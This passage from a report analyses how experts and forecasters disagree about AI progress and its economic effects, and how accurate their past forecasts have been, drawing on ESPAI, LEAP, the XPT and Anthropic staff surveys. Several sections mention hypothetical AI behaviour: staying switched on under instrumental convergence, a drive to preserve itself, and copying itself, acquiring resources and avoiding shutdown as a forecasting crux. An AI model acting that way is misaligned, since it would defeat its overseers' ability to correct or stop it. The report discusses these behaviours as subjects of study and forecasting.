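| Individual uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
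| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2030, individual uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variance and disagreement for 16%. Much of that uncertainty probably has little to do with AI, since recessions and trade wars also affect growth. Disagreement matters more for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where it accounts for 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI experts.

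Nearly all of the disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy, not how capable it will become. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about AI's economic effects and disagree about its capabilities.

Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, but this disagreement has little effect on their overall growth forecasts. An economist who gives the typical answers puts the chance of rapid progress at 14% and forecasts growth of 3.3% if it happens and 2.5% overall. Growth without rapid progress must then be about 2.4%, since 0.14 × 3.3 + 0.86 × 2.4 is about 2.5, so rapid progress adds only about 0.9 percentage points. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, and moving across that whole range would change this economist's overall forecast by only 0.12 points. By contrast,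 the middle half of forecasts for growth under rapid progress runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

The result therefore depends on economists' belief that even very capable AI would raise growth only modestly. If they expected it to bring 30% growth, the same disagreement about the chance of rapid progress would change their forecasts by about 3.7 points. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect AI to have effects that large.

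Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 16.8% and 60%, and the decomposition counts the resulting differences in growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are close, at 2.0% and 2.6%, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes the overall forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may imagine different abilities when they read the same scenario, though participants' written explanations suggest that most understood the scenarios in similar ways.

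LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main study, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2025–2029.

Groups can also disagree for a different reason. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore disagreed about what AI will be able to do but had similar views of how automation relates to unemployment. This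 pattern is closer to Cunningham's account.

These findings are compatible because Karger and colleagues mainly measured differences among economists, while Sacher and colleagues compared the public with people who build AI. A decomposition only measures disagreement among participants, and Karger and colleagues say that their sample and scenarios may miss the people with the most extreme expectations of progress.

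## Why experts disagree, and whether discussion brings them closer

Experts disagree partly because of how survey questions are worded and how answers are pooled, but also because they differ in their backgrounds, in what they know and in what they assume about how technology develops. Discussion can reduce disagreement when some experts have information that others lack, but those who weigh the same information differently may talk for months without agreeing.

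### Who answers the surveys

Survey results would be misleading if researchers with unusual views were more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

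People missing from a survey change its results only if their views differ from those of the people who answered, and most of these groups differ little. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. Respondents with at least 20 years in their field were slightly less worried, with 48% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample. Pew Research Center (2025) found that men were more optimistic than women in its 2024 survey of AI experts.

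Region made a bigger difference. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and the 2016 and 2022 rounds showed a gap in the same direction. The reason is unclear. Because people in Asia were less likely to respond, the headline date may be slightly too late. About 39% of those who answered the HLMI question had studied in Asia. Raising that share to 46% (39% divided by 0.84) would make the average date earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than a year.

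Even 11 years is small compared with the range of individual answers. The middle 70% of respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI anywhere from 7 to 50 years away, so people with similar backgrounds must disagree far more than the regions do. Respondents may not realise this, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

These checks are little help in learning what people at the leading AI companies think, because "industry" includes anyone who works for a business. A few hundred people at those companies could hold very different views without changing the industry median.

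### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered. Of the staff, 91% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The public's figure was 44% in a second survey in September. The comparison shows the views of people whom ESPAI mostly misses, though it is not between two groups of experts.

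The staff may be more optimistic because they have seen more. They can often try models before release, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six times as many hours as the company's employees. In its research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. 59% of staff said AI cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work.

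This experience seems to affect what people expect for the economy. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, which gave growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the median adult and 17.1% for the median staff member. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. Both growth figures come from the model, and nobody gave them as forecasts. When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked the American public about growth directly, the median answer was only 2.4% for 2025 to 2029.

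About a quarter of each group thought that today's AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if inside knowledge explained the gap in their forecasts, the groups would also disagree about the present. This point is fair but not decisive, because people who have used a series of unreleased models may know no more than others about what AI can do today and still know more about how quickly it is improving.

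In the survey, American workers expected, on average, that AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030. The average was 33% for those in computing, engineering and science, 40% for regular AI users in those fields, and 75% for Anthropic's staff. As a rough estimate, having a technical job and using AI regularly account for at most 12 of the 47 points between the staff and other workers. The other 35 could come from inside knowledge, selection or self-interest.

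Selection very likely plays some part, because people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. They then work among colleagues who think the same. Self-interest may also play a part, since Anthropic sells AI and was preparing to list its shares when it published the survey. But most of the staff also expected American unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, up from 4.2%, which is an unlikely forecast to give if they wanted to make the company look good.

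Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI. That lead could justify its staff expecting each ability about 18 months sooner than other people do. It could not explain why 19% to 40% of American adults, depending on the task, said AI would "never" be able to do it, when at most 2% of the staff did. Some of the staff's optimism can be tested soon, because nine in ten expected AI to carry out a research study on its own by 2027.

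### What experts know about the arguments

Researchers on each side of the debate about AI risk tend to think the other side is badly informed. In the 2023 ESPAI round, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. People who worry about the risks often reply that sceptical researchers have never studied the arguments.

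Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested that reply by surveying 111 AI experts, who rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One safety idea was instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

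Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 58% knew as little about scalable oversight. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Those who knew more were less dismissive of the risk. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

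Field also found that opinions clustered. Respondents who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The opposite cluster includes the view that AI is an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. These are correlations, and the experts do not divide into two camps. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% (43% + 77% − 100%) must have agreed with both.

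Knowledge explains only a small part of the disagreement in this sample. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which when squared means that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. It is also unclear whether learning about the arguments makes people worry or worried people are the ones who read about them. The same uncertainty applies to ESPAI, where respondents who had thought a lot about the matter gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

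An experiment within Field's survey could in principle separate cause from effect. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Participants' concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

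This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew more. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued after it, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. About 10% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the work. Every average reported for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave those answers.

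### What experts assume

Two experts can know the same facts and still make different forecasts, because those facts are not enough to determine how AI will develop. One open question is what happens when AI does most of the research on AI. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ, where L is research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If AI multiplies research labour by ten and computing power stays the same, progress becomes 10ᵃ times as fast, which is 1.6 times if *a* is 0.2, 3.2 times if 0.5 and 6.3 times if 0.8.

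Nobody knows the right value of *a*, or whether such a simple formula would hold when labour is that plentiful. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's step-by-step personal forecast, calls this one of its biggest gaps. Self-improvement could stall for lack of computing power or speed up enormously. The forecast gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a different view of self-improvement could make that date much earlier or later.

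Experts also disagree about how fast a capable system would spread through the economy. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that inventing methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds, and that AI will therefore take decades to transform society, as earlier technologies did. The Astral Codex Ten forecast instead gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread, but AI could do much of the work of installing itself and training staff, and early AI products have spread faster than computers did.

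Forecasts of AI's consequences depend heavily on the assumed delay between the arrival of capable AI and its effects. Two people who both expect capable AI in 2034 could still disagree by twenty years about when half of knowledge work will be automated. Someone who assumes a ten-year delay would expect it in 2044, while someone who assumes a thirty-year delay would expect it in 2064.

Finally, forecasters differ in how much they trust recent trends compared with base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, has been growing exponentially. If it doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, for example from one hour to half a working year. A forecaster who trusts the trend will expect very capable AI soon.

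Someone who prefers base rates might note that researchers have tried to build human-level AI for 70 years without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, then gives a chance of 10/(70 + 10 + 1), or 12%, for the next ten years. But the result depends on the starting year. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field, gives 10/(14 + 10 + 1), or 40%. Extrapolating trends is also unreliable, because trends can stop without warning. Forecasters can't determine from past data which method to trust in this case, so they may still disagree after a long discussion.

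### Four months of argument in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether discussion helps. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. (Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there cannot have been only 80.)

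The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next they joined mixed teams, and finally they saw another team's arguments. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and produce forecasts that both groups could accept.

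After four months of discussion, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views. The two groups later proved about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so neither could point to a better record.

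Knowledge of AI cannot fully explain the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. The experts on nuclear and biological risks gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction from AI, much closer to the AI experts' figure than to the superforecasters'. Both groups of experts had spent their careers on dangerous technologies. That work may have taught them how such dangers arise, or it may have attracted people already inclined to worry.

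Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants cared only about accuracy. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the result, as with a forecast for 2100. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. However, an unbiased forecaster who thinks the danger will come from much more powerful systems would show the same pattern.

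Sharing evidence may also fail to close a gap even when both groups respond to it in the same way. If both accepted an argument that doubled the odds of extinction, the superforecasters' median would rise from 0.38% to about 0.76%, and the AI experts' from 3% to about 5.8%. The difference between them would grow from 2.6 percentage points to about 5. Discussion brings people closer only if it gives one side evidence that the other already has, or changes how someone interprets the evidence.

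### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The XPT covered many kinds of risk, so participants had limited time for AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up on AI alone, as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants included a "concerned" group, all experts in the field, and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The experts spent a median of 31 hours reading about the subject and discussing it with people who held the opposite view, and the superforecasters spent a median of 80 hours.

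Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Its final median was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a test of the limits of the method.

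Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find evidence before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned group less worried if it didn't. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the top cruxes could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

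Even a good question may have little effect, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk estimate now | Risk estimate after "yes" | Risk estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 40% | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.12% | 1% | 0.02% |

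For the expert, 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% = 20%. If the answer is "yes", both become more worried and the sceptic's estimate rises eightfold, but the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 25. If the answer is "no", the gap shrinks to 16 points, so they remain far apart either way.

The institute found little evidence that the groups misunderstood each other, or that different expectations for the years up to 2030 explained most of their disagreement. They differed more about the long run and about how the world works, such as how quickly it can change and how hard humanity is to destroy. Such views rest on a lifetime of evidence, so it is not surprising that two months of discussion hardly changed them.

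Part of the dispute was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including major falls in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. The comparison with shorter-term forecasts is loose, because the question also covered a broader set of outcomes. But many of the sceptics evidently thought that dangerous AI was possible and would take much longer to arrive than the concerned group expected.

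### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Conditional questions can show where a disagreement comes from even when nobody changes their mind. METR's 2025 pilot used such questions with its 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. They forecast whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms by counting a better algorithm as extra computing power.

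| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events for society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The condition in the second row cuts the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long, open-ended research projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The reasoning rests on a basic rule of probability, in which A is the acceleration and C is the condition:

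P(A) = P(C) × P(A | C) + P(not C) × P(A | not C)

If the two groups give similar probabilities of acceleration when AI succeeds at the projects, and similar probabilities when it fails, they must disagree about how likely it is to succeed. Suppose both would give acceleration a 3% chance if AI failed. For their overall forecast to be 20%, the experts must then think success is about 97% likely, because 0.97 × 20.5% + 0.03 × 3% is about 20%. For theirs to be 8%, the superforecasters must think success is only about 33% likely.

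But the published medians also fit another explanation. The experts' forecast hardly changed when they assumed AI would succeed on the projects, so they may have considered success weak evidence of acceleration. In that case, they might give a 50% chance of success, and a 19.5% chance of acceleration if AI failed. The two groups would then disagree about what the evidence means and arrive at similar numbers partly by chance. Asking for forecasts that assume AI fails would show which explanation is right.

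A condition is also useless if everyone already expects it to hold. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. Another condition increased the disagreement. The experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

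Conditional forecasts did not bring the two groups closer on AI's effects on society. Participants forecast four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast. For example, if forecasts of 0.4% and 18% both doubled, they would become 0.8% and 36%.

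The participants' explanations suggest that they disagree about society mainly because they expect different consequences from faster AI progress, rather than because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided about whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such rapid change. With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the exact medians mean little. But the gap remains even with a tenfold acceleration, which suggests that a useful next question would be about the world outside the laboratory, such as how quickly people could build power stations with AGI's help.

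## How accurate expert forecasts of AI have been

Experts and skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2022 on the questions that anyone can now check, which cover benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. However, some of the best-known public predictions expected progress too soon. Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI.

The record also overstates how much experts underestimate the pace of AI progress, because underestimates can be identified sooner than overestimates. Suppose experts expect AI to reach some test score in 2030. If a model reaches it in 2026, their forecast was too slow. If no model is close by then, the forecast may still be right or too optimistic, and this may not be clear until 2030. The fairest tests are therefore forecasts of what AI would achieve by a fixed date that has already passed.

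### Forecasts from 2022 about AI in 2025

XPT participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Three of these questions asked how well language models would score on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities in the table, and the Brier scores are calculated from them. For example, the experts' Brier score for the MATH question is (0.214 − 1)² = 0.62.

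| What happened | Experts' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

Both groups did clearly worse than a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who would average a Brier score of 1/3. That is a slightly fairer baseline than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A benchmark score can take almost any value, so these probabilities are best read as the chance of a score at least as high as the one the models achieved. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have given a low chance to a surprisingly high score. Over many questions, that forecaster's probabilities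 would spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which gives the average of 1/3.

Four questions is a small sample, though. If they were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give 20.1% or less to all four results, as the superforecasters did, only about once in 600 attempts (0.201⁴). But better language models helped with all four, so they are closer to a single question. In that case, the superforecasters' average of 9.7% looks more like a one-in-ten surprise, which could happen to a good forecaster. According to Sarma and colleagues, both experts and superforecasters also underestimated MATH scores in an earlier experiment, which ran from 2021 to 2023.

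The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

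The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better scores on AI may therefore partly reflect experts' general optimism about their own fields, as well as their knowledge of language models.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the recent trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

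### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected fast progress

People who expected AI to advance quickly forecast benchmark results more accurately. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, from the website AI Digest, describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard about it through social media or the site's newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project scored the answers together.

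| Question about the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
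| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges did contain it, which is excellent calibration. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing its analysis, so the share for that row may be out of date.)

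The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median from after it was about 10% too high, so the errors mostly cancelled out when the forecasts were combined.

Participants did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Many assumed that AI companies' revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

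These forecasters overestimated public concern, which suggests that they did not underestimate everything. They expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, around three times the true share. Epoch AI suspects that many chose a round number without much thought.

Participants also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of the dangers of its models. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), model autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (30%). The average Brier score of the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many participants had not expected a model to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon so soon.

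### Benchmark forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's experts forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

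A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Since each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, the experts' 14% forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The forecast for 2030 is harder to defend because it left almost no room for progress in the five years after GPT-5.2, although a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by then.

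FrontierMath has several hundred problems, so luck matters less there. In LEAP's 2025 surveys, the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panellist, had forecast 97% for 2030.

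The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. For the experts' median to be right, the record could grow by only about 10% in the remaining seven and a half months. In October, Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track.

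The same result also makes the panel's longer forecast look slow. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, but going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes only about 1.4 doublings, or about eight months if the time horizon doubled every six months.

### Milestones and mathematics

Grace and colleagues report that in October 2023, ESPAI respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do several things without help by 2028. One was downloading a large language model and fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. AI can very probably do this now. RE-Bench includes a task of this kind, and the best AI's average score on the benchmark passed the human experts' baseline in 2025.

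Another milestone was building a payment-processing site from scratch. AI has probably reached it too, since by May 2026 the best model could complete most software tasks that take a person three hours. A third was composing a song that people cannot distinguish from a popular musician's new song. It is harder to settle whether AI has done this, because the result of a listening test would depend on the listeners and the musician.

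AI reaching these milestones is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too late, because an event with an even chance of happening by 2028 may well happen in 2025 or 2026. Respondents to the 2022 survey made a clearer error. They expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Mathematics surprised forecasters most. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median ESPAI respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem until about 2054. The example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

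In 2025, LEAP's experts had given a median chance of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports wide disagreement among the experts. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, for a score below 0.04, and another quarter gave less than 30%, for a score above 0.49.

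The timing of the solution was more surprising than the solution itself. If the chance is the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year (1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 60%). On that assumption, the median expert would have given about a 7% chance of a solution by the autumn of 2026. Todd, who expected fast progress, gave a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027.

Even shortly before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, forecasters thought it unlikely. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A Metaculus question posted by the user isinlor in 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, stood at 38% in November 2025. The higher figure isn't clear evidence of a better forecast, because the question had no early deadline and asked only whether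 AI would solve the next problem to be solved.

LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore the statement or dismiss it as corporate publicity. The optimists were right about the timing, although OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, published the Navier–Stokes solution.

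### Forecasts that were too fast

It would be wrong to conclude that company leaders are always worth believing. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven. Four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
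- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one prediction that came true was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, which the XPT's experts had given only an 8.6% chance. The tracker is small and selects the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders are in general.

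Todd judges company leaders much less harshly. In October 2026, Todd reviewed the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months had typically taken six to 18 months. Todd's assessment can be right even if most of the leaders' predictions failed, because a pass-or-fail record counts a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true.

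Todd's comparison also has a weakness. When progress is unusually fast, the people who predicted the fastest progress will score best, whether or not they had good reasons, though they would have scored worst if progress had stalled. A fair test of company leaders would have to include slower periods, in which experts can do badly, as Hinton did with his prediction about radiologists.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two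 companies passed $100 billion in July.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasters slightly underestimated the use of AI at work, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 when the true figure was 5.7%.

### Revisions as a test

Researchers can learn something about forecasts of human-level AI before it arrives by looking at how forecasters revise them. As with the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration, a consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later. Each revision may be large, but nobody should be able to predict its direction. A group that keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

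This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed year, not to the year in which the probability reaches 50%. Suppose someone in 2016 thought HLMI had the same chance of arriving every year, about 1.5%, which puts the 50% date 45 years ahead, in 2061. If eight years passed without HLMI or any surprising news, the 50% date would still be 45 years ahead, in 2069. The 50% date can therefore move later even if the forecaster made no mistake.

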